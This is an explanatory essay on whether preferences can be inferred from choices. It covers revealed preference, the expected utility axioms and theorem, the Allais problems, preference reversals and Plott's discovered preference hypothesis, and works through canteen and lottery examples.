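# Expected Utility Theory and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis: Can Human Preferences Be Inferred from Choices?

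## Choice, preference and revealed preference

Expected utility theory is an account of what it means to have coherent preferences among risky options, and economists use it to measure those preferences from choices. The discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott named in 1996, is the claim that people have coherent underlying preferences and that their choices come to express them with practice, incentives and feedback. Both rest on the older idea that an observer can work out what people prefer by watching what they choose.

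To infer a preference from a choice, an observer has to rule out other explanations or assume them away, and economists have worked out fairly exactly which assumptions this requires. If a woman in a canteen picks soup when the only other dish is a salad, she may prefer soup, as most onlookers would conclude. She may also have misread the labels or taken the nearest dish, and she may pick the salad tomorrow.

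### Two readings of preference

A menu is the set of options open to a person, and a choice is the option she takes from it. The options may be dishes, baskets of goods or lotteries (lists of possible outcomes with stated probabilities). A preference is a comparison of two options. She may prefer soup to salad, prefer salad to soup, or be indifferent between them. Choices are actions, but economists and philosophers disagree about what preferences are.

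Dietrich and List (2016) set out the two main positions in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Mentalists hold that a preference is a real state of a person's mind, which cannot be observed directly but for which there can be evidence, as there is for electrons. Behaviourists treat a preference as a redescription of what the person does. On their view, "she prefers soup to salad" means "she takes soup when she could have salad", and there is no further fact about her preference that an observer could get wrong.

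The behavioural reading appeals to economists because they have records of purchases but not of states of mind. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends a version in which the observer refers to mental states only when describing the options a person is choosing between. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out an argument that the behavioural reading makes explanations of choice circular. "Because she prefers it" should explain why a woman took the soup, but if her preference simply is her taking the soup, this amounts to saying that she took the soup because she took the soup.

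A behaviourist can reply that a person's preference is what she would choose if she faced the options, even if she never does. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, answers that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, which rests on the same evidence as a claim about what she prefers. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects both readings and treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different choosers.

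The discovered preference hypothesis needs something close to the mental reading of preference. Its proponents hold that inexperienced people have preferences that their choices fail to express, which would be impossible if preferences were merely a summary of those choices.

On either reading, economists usually require a preference ranking to meet the same two conditions. Here x ≽ y means "she prefers x to y or is indifferent between them".

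- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both, if she is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

If both conditions hold and the number of options is finite, she could list them all from best to worst, with ties on the same line. The conditions don't restrict what she likes. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that a person who is rational in the economist's sense might still have preferences that are irrational in the everyday sense.

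Real people may fail both conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives an example of each failure. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct, so her ranking is incomplete. Someone facing 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, may be indifferent between every cup and its neighbour but still clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the sweetest, so her indifference is not transitive. Hausman notes that incompleteness cannot arise on the behavioural reading, because a person who faces two options always does something, and whatever she does counts as her preference.

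### The weak axiom

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on choices. Economists had largely stopped treating utility as a quantity of pleasure and used it only to rank options by preference, but Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Historians disagree about how far he meant to go. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) disputes the common picture of the young Samuelson as a committed behaviourist and finds that he was advocating an approach based on preference rankings from about mid-1938.

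If a person chose x when y was available, x is revealed preferred to y. In a shop, "available" means affordable. Suppose bread costs 1 a loaf and cheese 2 a piece, and a shopper spends 10 on four loaves and three pieces of cheese. She could also have afforded six loaves and one piece, which would have cost 8, so the basket she bought is revealed preferred to that one.

Ten years later Samuelson wrote that a consumer's behaviour in the market reveals a preference pattern "if there is such a consistent pattern". The weak axiom of revealed preference is a test of that consistency. For a person who takes exactly one option from each menu, it requires that if she ever takes x from a menu containing y, she never takes y from a menu containing x. A looser version allows for ties. Suppose the two prices swap, so that bread costs 2 and cheese 1, and the shopper now buys six loaves and one piece for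 13. She could have bought her old basket for 11, so each basket is now revealed preferred to the other, which breaks the axiom.

If the canteen can serve pasta as well as soup and salad, there are four possible menus with at least two dishes. Here is what three customers choose from each.

| Menu | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad, pasta | Soup | Soup | Soup |
| Soup, salad | Soup | Salad | Soup |
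| Soup, pasta | Soup | Soup | Pasta |
| Salad, pasta | Salad | Salad | Salad |

Ana's choices all fit one ranking, with soup first, then salad, then pasta. No ranking fits Ben's choices, because he takes soup from the full menu, which would put soup above salad, but takes salad when soup is the only alternative. Carla's choices form a cycle, with soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup. She breaks the axiom because she takes soup when pasta is available and pasta when soup is available.

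Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, use a case with the same structure as Ben's to show what consistency means in practice. If Ben chooses from all three dishes at once, he takes soup. If the canteen offers him pasta first, and then a choice between soup and salad if he declines, he ends up with salad. What Ben eats depends on how the canteen offers the dishes, while Ana eats soup either way.

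A customer who obeys the weak axiom on every menu must have a ranking that fits her choices. Hausman sketches a general proof, which is short when the customer chooses exactly one dish from each menu. Her ranking is complete because she chooses a dish from every pair. It is also transitive. If she chooses x over y and y over z, then when all three are on the menu the axiom rules out y, which she rejected for x, and z, which she rejected for y. She therefore chooses x from the three, and since z was also available, the axiom requires her to choose x over z when they are the only two dishes.

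The proof only works if the observer sees all the menus. If the canteen had offered its dishes only in pairs, no two dishes would have appeared together on more than one menu, so Carla would never have broken the weak axiom. Still, no ranking would have fitted her choices. Economists with incomplete data therefore use a strong axiom, which extends the condition to chains of choices. If x is revealed preferred to y, and y to z, Carla must not choose z when x is available.

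Passing a consistency test on a few menus does not prove much either. A customer can choose one dish from each of the four menus in 24 ways, and six of these fit a ranking without ties, so a customer who picked at random would look consistent one time in four.

### From a ranking to a preference

Suppose, though, that Ana's choices satisfy the weak axiom however many menus she is given. Rubinstein and Salant separate three assumptions that economists ordinarily make about someone like her: she correctly identifies the options in front of her; her choices fit some ranking, called her behavioural preferences; and that ranking is identical to her mental preferences, meaning her actual attitudes to the dishes. The weak axiom tests whether her choices fit a ranking, but not whether that ranking matches her attitudes.

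In one of their examples, a person receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order, and chooses A without considering what is in the files, because they like whichever file is on top. An observer would suppose that the person thinks A is the better candidate. The same could happen in the canteen if the dishes were always laid out in the order soup, salad, pasta. A customer who took the first dish she came to would produce exactly the same column as Ana, without having any opinion about soup.

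In Rubinstein and Salant's other example, a person has a clear notion of what makes him happy, but a fault in his "operating system" makes him behave so as to minimise it. His choices fit a ranking, but it is the reverse of his real one. If Ana likes pasta best and soup least, but always ends up with the worst dish on the menu, her column again looks just as it does in the table. Rubinstein and Salant call the case extreme, and it is hard to believe that many people live like this. But it shows that choices alone cannot reveal which ranking is the real one, however many menus we observe, because any choices that come from picking the best on one ranking could also come from picking the worst on the reverse ranking.

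An observer could rearrange the counter to identify the customer who takes the first dish, but would need to record the order of the dishes as well as which ones were available. Rubinstein and Salant argue for models that include this kind of information, since shops and websites often present options as a list and the order is observable.

The ranking that fits Ana's choices may be all an observer needs to predict her lunch. But economists also want to use it to make claims about whether people are better off, and Rubinstein and Salant see no reason to assume that the ranking behind a person's choices reflects her well-being. Some preferences that matter for such claims never show up in choices. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each choose action a or action b. Both players like it best when both choose a, next best when both choose b, and least when their actions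 differ. Everyone would say that the pair would do better to settle on a. Yet neither player ever chooses between "both a" and "both b", because neither controls what the other does.

A failed test also needs interpretation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices have the same form as Ben's and violate the weak axiom, but she isn't confused. The natural repair is to treat "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple, with an orange left for someone else" as different options, which removes the violation.

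Hausman points out that the same repair would make anyone's choices consistent. If pasta when the alternative is soup counts as a different dish from pasta when the alternative is salad, Carla's choices no longer form a circle. To prevent this, somebody has to say which differences between options are worth caring about, and the choices themselves do not settle that. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The weak axiom is still useful in a setting like a canteen, where it is usually obvious what the options are. But the observer supplies the description, and a verdict of "inconsistent" is only as reliable as the assumption that the customer sees the options the same way.

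Anyone who infers a preference from a choice therefore makes two assumptions that the choice alone cannot establish. The first is that a stable preference exists, so that Ana, for example, ranks the dishes the same way from one menu to the next. Without this assumption, an observer cannot compare Monday's lunch with Tuesday's, because Ben may have gone off soup, which is not irrational. The second is that the choice expresses the preference, which it does not if the customer misread a label or took whatever came first. Either assumption can fail even when the choices look orderly. The person who minimises his own happiness has a stable preference and acts against it, whereas the customer who takes the first dish may have no preference among the dishes. Proponents of the discovered preference hypothesis accept the first assumption, but they expect choices to express the preference only once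 people have had enough practice, incentive and feedback.

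## How expected utility theory turns choices into utilities

A ranking shows the order in which someone likes her options, but not how much she prefers one to another. Ana's choices in the canteen rank soup first, salad second and pasta third. She might think salad is nearly as good as soup, or barely better than pasta. An economist can assign the three dishes the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, and both sets fit Ana's choices.

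Choices between lotteries narrow this down. Suppose the canteen offers Ana either a salad or a coin toss, with soup if the coin lands heads and pasta if it lands tails. If she takes the salad, then salad is in some sense closer to soup than to pasta for her, and expected utility theory makes that sense exact. According to the theory, each outcome has a number called its utility, and a person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

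The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed this in 1738 to solve a puzzle about a game of chance. In a modern version from Starmer (2000), *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is $2ⁿ, so every possible toss adds $1 to the average prize, which is therefore infinite. Bernoulli believed that most people would still pay only a small amount to play. He suggested that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. For a player with no other money, the game then has the same expected utility as $4.

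Bernoulli took numerical utilities for granted, but economists in the first half of the twentieth century were trying to do without them. They became interested in his theory again after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof in 1947. It showed that an economist can derive a person's utilities from their preferences between lotteries, as long as those preferences obey a few conditions.

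### The axioms

Expected utility theory starts with a fixed list of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ. A lottery p is a list of probabilities (p₁, …, pₙ), one for each outcome, that add up to 1. Mixing lotteries p and r makes a third lottery, αp + (1−α)r, in which the person plays p with probability α and r otherwise. If p is a 60% chance of £100 and r is nothing for certain, mixing them with α = 0.25 gives a 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% chance of £100.

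As before, p ≽ q means that she prefers p to q or is indifferent between them. Strict preference is written p ≻ q, and indifference is written p ~ q. The usual modern version of the theory has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries p, q and r.

- Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p (or both).
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there is some probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, for which αp + (1−α)r ~ q.
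- Independence: for every α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r.

The first two conditions apply to any preference ranking, but they are harder to meet here because they also cover gambles. Someone who could not say whether she would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda now has to rank every gamble over those two losses as well.

Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If p is £100, q is £40 and r is death, there must be some chance of dying at which a gamble between £100 and death is exactly as good to her as a certain £40. People who cross a busy road to collect a slightly larger sum of money make this kind of trade, even if it sounds monstrous.

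Starmer explains that if a person's preferences satisfy these three axioms, an economist can give every lottery a number V(p) so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher number. These numbers only rank the lotteries, and the axioms leave open how V depends on the probabilities. For example, the person might care a great deal about the difference between a 99% and a 100% chance, and hardly at all about the difference between 50% and 51%.

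Independence removes that freedom, and it gives the theory most of its empirical content. Suppose Ana prefers soup to salad and must order one of them before the canteen rolls a die. If the die shows 1 or 2, she gets what she ordered, and otherwise she gets pasta. Independence requires her to order soup. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* gives the usual reasoning: both orders lead to pasta with the same probability, and if she gets pasta she is equally well off whatever she ordered, so only the case where she gets her order should affect her choice. This argument relies on the fact that a lottery produces only one of its outcomes, so Ana will never eat the soup and the pasta together. It would fail for ordinary goods, because having bread can make cheese more attractive.

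Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence as a separate axiom. According to Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, it emerged gradually as other writers reworked their system after the war. Mongin also draws attention to an assumption hidden in the notation, which he calls the principle of compound lotteries. Since a lottery is defined only by its final probabilities, a 25% chance of a ticket with a 60% chance of £100 is the same lottery as a 15% chance of £100. People may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as the same.

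### The theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, in its modern form, is that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries p and q:

p ≽ q if and only if p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ).

The function u is also unique up to a positive linear transformation. If another function v represents the same preferences in the same way, then v = a + bu for some number a and some positive number b.

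The proof also shows how to measure u. Suppose Ana likes soup best, pasta least and salad somewhere in between. Consider lotteries that give her soup with some probability and pasta otherwise. Independence implies that she prefers a higher chance of soup to a lower one. Continuity implies that at some chance of soup, she likes the lottery exactly as much as salad. Only one chance can do this, because she would prefer any higher chance and like any lower one less. If this chance is 70%, we can assign soup a utility of 1, pasta 0 and salad 0.7.

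Suppose a lottery gives her salad with probability 50%, soup with probability 20% and pasta with probability 30%. By independence, replacing the salad with a 70% chance of soup makes the lottery neither better nor worse for her. Her total chance of soup is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.55, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. The same replacement shows that every lottery on the menu is exactly as good to her as a chance of soup equal to its expected utility. Since she prefers a higher chance of soup to a lower one, she ranks all the lotteries by expected utility.

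### Probabilities as well as utilities

This method takes the probabilities as given, which works for a roulette wheel but not for tomorrow's weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities from her choices as well.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether Ana thinks rain tomorrow is more likely than a win for the local football team. He lets her choose between two bets, one paying £100 if it rains and the other paying £100 if the team wins. The prize is the same, so how much she likes money cannot explain her choice. If she prefers the bet on rain, he concludes that she thinks rain is more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires her to choose the same way whatever the prize, provided she prefers winning to losing. Without this axiom, the observer might conclude that she thinks rain is more likely than a win when he offers £100, but less likely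 when he offers a bicycle.

To measure her probability of rain, he can compare bets on rain with bets on which ball will be drawn from a bag of 100, where she considers every ball equally likely. If she is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on 30 particular balls, her probability of rain is 0.3. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, set out Savage's six axioms for options with finitely many possible consequences. The axioms include completeness, transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which plays much the same role as independence. Under this principle, if two options have the same consequence in some event, her preference between them must not depend on what that consequence is. Savage's last axiom requires that the possible states of the world can be divided ever more finely, which rules out a finite list of states. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove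 the result from weaker assumptions that allow some finite lists.

Someone who satisfies the axioms has exactly one set of probabilities, and her utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This assumes that £100 is worth as much to Ana on a wet day as on a dry one, which may be false.

### Measuring one person's utility

Since the theorem leaves the zero and the unit free, an economist who wants to measure the utility of money can choose them. Suppose he sets u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1 and wants to find the utility of £40 for a woman named Dora. He offers her £40 for sure or a chance of £100. She takes the £40 when the chance is 50% and the gamble when it is 70%. After some narrowing down, he finds that she is indifferent at 60%, so the two options must have equal expected utility:

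u(£40) = 0.6 × u(£100) + 0.4 × u(£0) = 0.6.

Dora is risk-averse because she would be just as happy with a certain £40 as with a 60% chance of £100, which pays £60 on average. If she cared only about average winnings, she would have been indifferent between £40 and a 40% chance of £100. The theory represents risk aversion as a utility curve that gets flatter as the amount of money grows. Dora's first £40 adds 0.6 to her utility, while the next £60 adds only 0.4.

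With a few more measurements, the economist could predict choices he has never seen. Say Dora is also indifferent between £70 and an 85% chance of £100, so that u(£70) = 0.85. Then she should turn down a 70% chance of £70 in favour of £40 for sure, because 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, just under the 0.6 utility of £40. If the chance rises to 71%, the expected utility is 0.6035 and she should accept. The predictions are this precise because the theory assumes she weights each utility by exactly its probability.

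Like a temperature scale, the utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. If the economist uses v = 10 + 50u instead, then £0, £40 and £100 have utilities of 10, 40 and 60, and all his predictions stay the same. The ratio between the two steps also stays the same, since 0.6 to 0.4 equals 30 to 20. But he cannot meaningfully say that £100 has 1.67 times the utility of £40, because on the new scale the figure is 1.5. He also cannot compare Dora's utilities with anyone else's. If he sets u(£100) = 1 for both her and Ben, that choice of unit does not show that they value £100 equally.

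He cannot change the scale in other ways. Squaring the utilities, for example, gives 0, 0.36 and 1. This keeps the three sums of money in the right order, but it implies that Dora would rather have a 50% chance of £100 than £40 for sure, which contradicts the preference she has already shown.

The economist can also check his measurement. Mix each of Dora's two options with nothing, keeping a quarter of the original chance. The certain £40 becomes a 25% chance of £40, and the 60% chance of £100 becomes a 15% chance of £100. Independence requires her to be indifferent between these too. Suppose that she isn't, and that what she finds just as good as a 25% chance of £40 is a 12% chance of £100. Then

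0.25 × u(£40) = 0.12 × u(£100), so u(£40) = 0.48.

The same person's choices now imply two different utilities for £40. Rescaling cannot reconcile them, because both measurements used the same zero and unit. The theory does not indicate which is right. The economist may prefer the first because the question was simpler, or the second because neither option was certain, but he would need some further reason to trust either.

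Dora might have misjudged one of the indifference points, and some experimenters would attribute a small gap to that. Moscati (2016) describes two early experiments that measured utility this way, one by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee in 1948–49 and the other by Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel in 1954. Both groups concluded that their results supported expected utility theory and the measurability of utility. But in *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985*, Moscati (2017) finds that from the mid-1970s researchers grew sceptical both of the theory and of what the measurements meant.

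### The Allais problems

Much of the evidence against the theory came from choice problems devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented the best-known pair in 1952. The amounts were in French francs.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 million for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of 100 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of 500 million, 90% chance of nothing |

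Allais expected very prudent people to choose the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. No utility function allows this combination. Set u(0) = 0 and write the amounts in millions. The first choice implies

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), and therefore 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500).

The second choice implies

0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100).

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are. Even extreme caution cannot reconcile them, because any utility function that gives a higher expected utility to the certain 100 million also gives a higher expected utility to the 11% chance of 100 million in the second problem.

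The algebra shows that the two choices violate the theory, but not which axiom they violate. To find out, Mongin introduces a lottery L that gives 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11% chance of L is a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing. So in both problems, the safer option includes an 11% chance of 100 million, and the riskier option replaces it with an 11% chance of L. The remaining 89% gives 100 million under both options in the first problem and nothing under both in the second. Independence requires a person to ignore what the options have in common, so if she prefers 100 million to L in the first problem, she must also prefer it in the second.

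This reasoning uses the principle of compound lotteries, so a defender of independence could blame that principle instead. The rewriting splits a certain 100 million into an 11% chance and an 89% chance of the same 100 million, and Mongin remarks that this substitution may not be harmless. Researchers long took it for granted, but some now study whether such splitting changes people's choices.

Economists call the pattern the common consequence effect. In Starmer's general form, both options give an outcome c with probability 1−p. With probability p, one option gives a modest prize y and the other gives a chance at a larger prize. If independence holds, changing c cannot change the choice. But in many experiments, people tend to choose the safer option when c equals y, which guarantees them y, and the riskier option when c is nothing.

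Allais was arguing about what a rational person could choose. Psychologists and economists soon tested how many people choose the way he described, which is a separate question from the dispute over whether these prudent choosers are making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 participants made the combination of choices that Allais had predicted.

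The classic figures come from *Prospect Theory*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979). They used smaller sums, in Israeli pounds, when a typical family's income was about 3,000 a month. Of 72 respondents, 82% preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When Kahneman and Tversky removed the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The first majority implies that 0.34 u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 u(2,500), and the second implies the reverse.

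Allais's other problem, the common ratio problem, is the one that caught Dora. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the 3,000. They also asked them to choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. This time 65% went for the 4,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four. With u(0) = 0, the majority choices imply

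u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000) and 0.25 u(3,000) < 0.20 u(4,000).

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 u(4,000), which contradicts the first. Dora's choices would violate expected utility theory in the same way if the economist offered her simple choices instead of looking for points of indifference. She would take £40 over a 50% chance of £100, but she would prefer a 12.5% chance of £100 to a 25% chance of £40.

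The attraction of certainty seems to be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Kahneman and Tversky found a similar switch when neither option was certain. Of 66 respondents, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. The larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one in both cases, so the theory requires the same choice.

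Random mistakes don't explain these results well either. If everyone has an expected utility ranking but sometimes picks the wrong option by accident, equally often in either direction and less than half the time, then the option most people prefer should win a majority in both problems of a pair. In Kahneman and Tversky's results, the majority preference switches between the two problems. But their respondents were answering questions about imaginary money, with no feedback and little chance to practise. The discovered preference hypothesis depends on whether the pattern survives when the money is real and the choices are repeated.

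### Violations without confusion

People who make Allais's choices may still have coherent preferences. Their choices conflict with independence, but they may still have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. Starmer separates violations that some other well-defined ranking could explain, mostly violations of independence, from evidence that people have no well-defined ranking at all. By 2000, economists had proposed well over ten alternatives to expected utility theory, most of which kept completeness, transitivity and continuity but relaxed independence.

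In one family of alternatives, which includes rank-dependent utility theory, people weight outcomes by some function of the probabilities and not by the probabilities themselves. For a gamble with a single prize, the value is the weight w(p) of the chance of winning times the utility of the prize. Suppose that for Dora a 12% chance has a weight of 0.15, a 25% chance has a weight of 0.3 and a 60% chance has a weight of 0.5. Certainty has a weight of 1. Her first answer then gives

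u(£40) = 0.5 × u(£100) = 0.5.

Her second answer gives

0.3 × u(£40) = 0.15 × u(£100), so u(£40) = 0.5 again.

Now both answers fit a single utility, which differs from both numbers the economist got from expected utility theory. If Dora's choices work like this, his two measurements disagreed because he assumed she treated a 60% chance as exactly 0.6. But I chose these weights to make the example work, and with only two observations, many others would fit too.

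### What the theorem proves

If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, then by the theorem an economist can represent them with a utility function and measure it. This is a substantial result because it lets observable choices determine strength of preference, which is otherwise a vague idea. But the theorem is mathematical, so it cannot show that Dora or anyone else has preferences that satisfy the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory still has wide support as an account of how people ought to choose, but researchers no longer generally regard it as an adequate description of how they do choose.

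Even if someone satisfies every axiom, her utilities can be interpreted in different ways. On the cautious reading, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and the utilities summarise her choices. On a bolder reading, they correspond to how strongly she desires each outcome, and these desires determine what she chooses. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, reports that there is still no consensus on whether utility functions correspond to anything in people's minds.

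The theorem does not by itself support the bolder reading. For Bernoulli, people got utility from outcomes, and this explained how they valued gambles. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, as the HET Website points out, preferences over lotteries come first and the economist derives the utilities of outcomes from them. "Dora chose the £40 because it has a higher expected utility" then risks the same circularity as explanations that appeal to preferences on the behavioural reading.

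As Starmer observes, a person's utility function has to reflect her attitude to taking chances as well as her attitude to the outcomes. So u(£40) = 0.6 does not necessarily mean that £40 would give Dora 60% of the satisfaction of £100. Two people could both have a utility of 0.6 for £40 for different reasons. The first is relaxed about risk, but once she has £40 she has less use for more money. The second would get two and a half times as much satisfaction from £100 as from £40, but she hates gambling. They make the same choices between lotteries, so we can't tell them apart from those choices.

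The uniqueness part of the theorem shows that only one utility function, up to a choice of zero and unit, has an expected value that ranks the lotteries correctly. It does not show that people rank lotteries by their expected satisfaction. If Dora's satisfaction from money were the square of u, then £40 would give her 36% of the satisfaction of £100. She would then be ranking lotteries by the expected square root of her satisfaction, and all her choices would be the same.

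Utility in this sense does not measure welfare either. Dora might prefer her sister to receive £100 rather than receive it herself. If so, her sister getting the money has a higher utility for Dora, even if it leaves Dora poorer and no happier. The axioms concern the pattern of her preferences, not her motives, so they allow even a preference for ruining her own health if she holds it consistently.

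The theorem is also about preferences, while an economist observes choices. Mongin notes that the usual argument from the Allais problems assumes that choices match preferences. Without that assumption, Dora's conflicting answers can be understood in two ways. She may have no expected utility ranking, in which case 0.6 and 0.48 each record only her answer to one question. Or she may have one that at least one of her answers failed to express, in which case £40 has a correct utility for her that the economist does not yet know.

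## What the discovered preference hypothesis claims

Dora's conflicting answers about £40 break the independence axiom, but a more complicated ranking could still explain them. In 1968 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported a pattern that is much harder to fit to any ranking. Charles Plott was one of the economists who tried to eliminate it.

### Preference reversal

Suppose an experimenter shows Dora two bets. The "P bet" (P for probability) gives her a 90% chance of £10, and the "$ bet" gives her a 25% chance of £40. She chooses the P bet. The experimenter then asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet if she owned it. She says £8 for the P bet and £11 for the $ bet. This is a preference reversal, because she chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other.

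If her prices are accurate, her preferences go in a circle. She prefers the P bet to the $ bet, which is as good to her as £11. She prefers £11 to £8, which is as good to her as the P bet. Changing how she weights probabilities would not remove the circle, because no ranking can put the P bet above itself.

The inconsistency is also mostly in one direction. As Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) explain in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, many people choose the P bet but price the $ bet higher, while few do the opposite. Carelessness would not normally produce this asymmetry.

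Dora might have named high prices out of a habit of bargaining. To discourage this, experimenters often use a procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Dora names her lowest price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for that amount. Otherwise she keeps the bet and plays it. If the $ bet is really worth £8 to her and she asks for £11, an offer of £9 leaves her holding the bet when she would rather have had the money. But the random offer makes the pricing question itself a lottery, so an honest price is only sure to be best for someone whose preferences satisfy independence. Some apparent circles may therefore be violations of independence.

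David Grether and Plott set out to test the finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggested that no principle of optimisation lay behind even the simplest human choices. They described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They varied the method in ways that might have removed the effect, but according to Collins and James (2015), it persisted through all these variations. If anything, reversals were more common when Grether and Plott paid people according to their answers. This is stronger evidence than another demonstration by psychologists would have been, because the experimenters were hoping for the opposite result.

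### Why Plott kept the rational model

In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott (1986) conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but argued that economists retain it "because neither an alternative theory nor an alternative general principle accomplishes so much". Economists have used the theory to build successful models of bidding, speculation and signalling, to help explain results after the event, and to design new institutions.

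Experimenters also use the theory to give people preferences. If an experimenter promises a buyer £5 for every token she buys, he knows that a token is worth £5 to her, provided she wants more money. He can then check whether a market with such buyers and sellers reaches the price the theory predicts.

This is a good reason to keep a theory of markets, but a weaker reason to believe that people have coherent preferences of their own, because the experimenter supplies the values in such experiments. A market in £5 tokens might work perfectly even if none of the traders could say consistently what a coffee mug or a gamble was worth to them.

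### The hypothesis and its parts

Ten years later Plott proposed a way to accept the psychologists' results without giving up the rational model. *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) opens by contrasting psychologists, who study thought, with economists, who study choices in markets, committees and other organisations. Economists have mostly taken no interest in the thinking behind those choices.

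The discovered preference hypothesis, as Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, holds that each person has coherent preferences but does not necessarily reveal them in her decisions. Biases can influence her when a task is unfamiliar, but with sufficient incentives and experience she arrives at what Plott called "considered choices", which reflect stable underlying preferences. Plott described rationality as a "process of discovery". He wrote, as quoted by Tufano (2008) in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, that people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice". He included attitudes to risk among the things they discover.

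Plott divided the process into three stages. In the first, inexperienced people choose purposefully but short-sightedly, and their choices can look erratic or biased. In the second, after practice and with incentives, they take proper account of their options and constraints. In the third, they also anticipate that other people will choose rationally, which matters in a market or a committee. The outcome of a gamble on the roll of a die doesn't depend on what other people choose, so the dispute over expected utility theory is mostly about whether practice moves people from the first stage to the second.

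The hypothesis combines several claims, and the evidence for one may do nothing for another.

- Existence: a person has underlying preferences that do not depend on how anyone presents the options or asks about them.
- Coherence: those preferences fit a single ranking. For choices between lotteries, defenders usually mean an expected utility ranking.
- Distortion: when a task is unfamiliar, her choices may fail to express her preferences.
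- Convergence: practice, incentives and feedback bring her choices closer to her preferences.
- Relevance: the choices that matter most to economists are mostly of the practised kind.

Few people would dispute that mistakes can distort choices. For example, someone who presses the wrong button on a vending machine makes a choice that does not express a preference.

Preferences can be coherent in a weaker sense, by forming a stable ranking, or in a stronger sense, by also satisfying independence. If practice led Dora to always follow a stable ranking that violates independence, she would have discovered a coherent preference but would still make Allais's choices. So if violations of independence survived any amount of practice, they would be strong evidence against the claim that people's underlying preferences obey expected utility theory, but weaker evidence against the claim that people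 have underlying preferences at all. Persistent preference reversals would be stronger evidence against this second claim, as long as the prices are accurate, because they conflict with every ranking.

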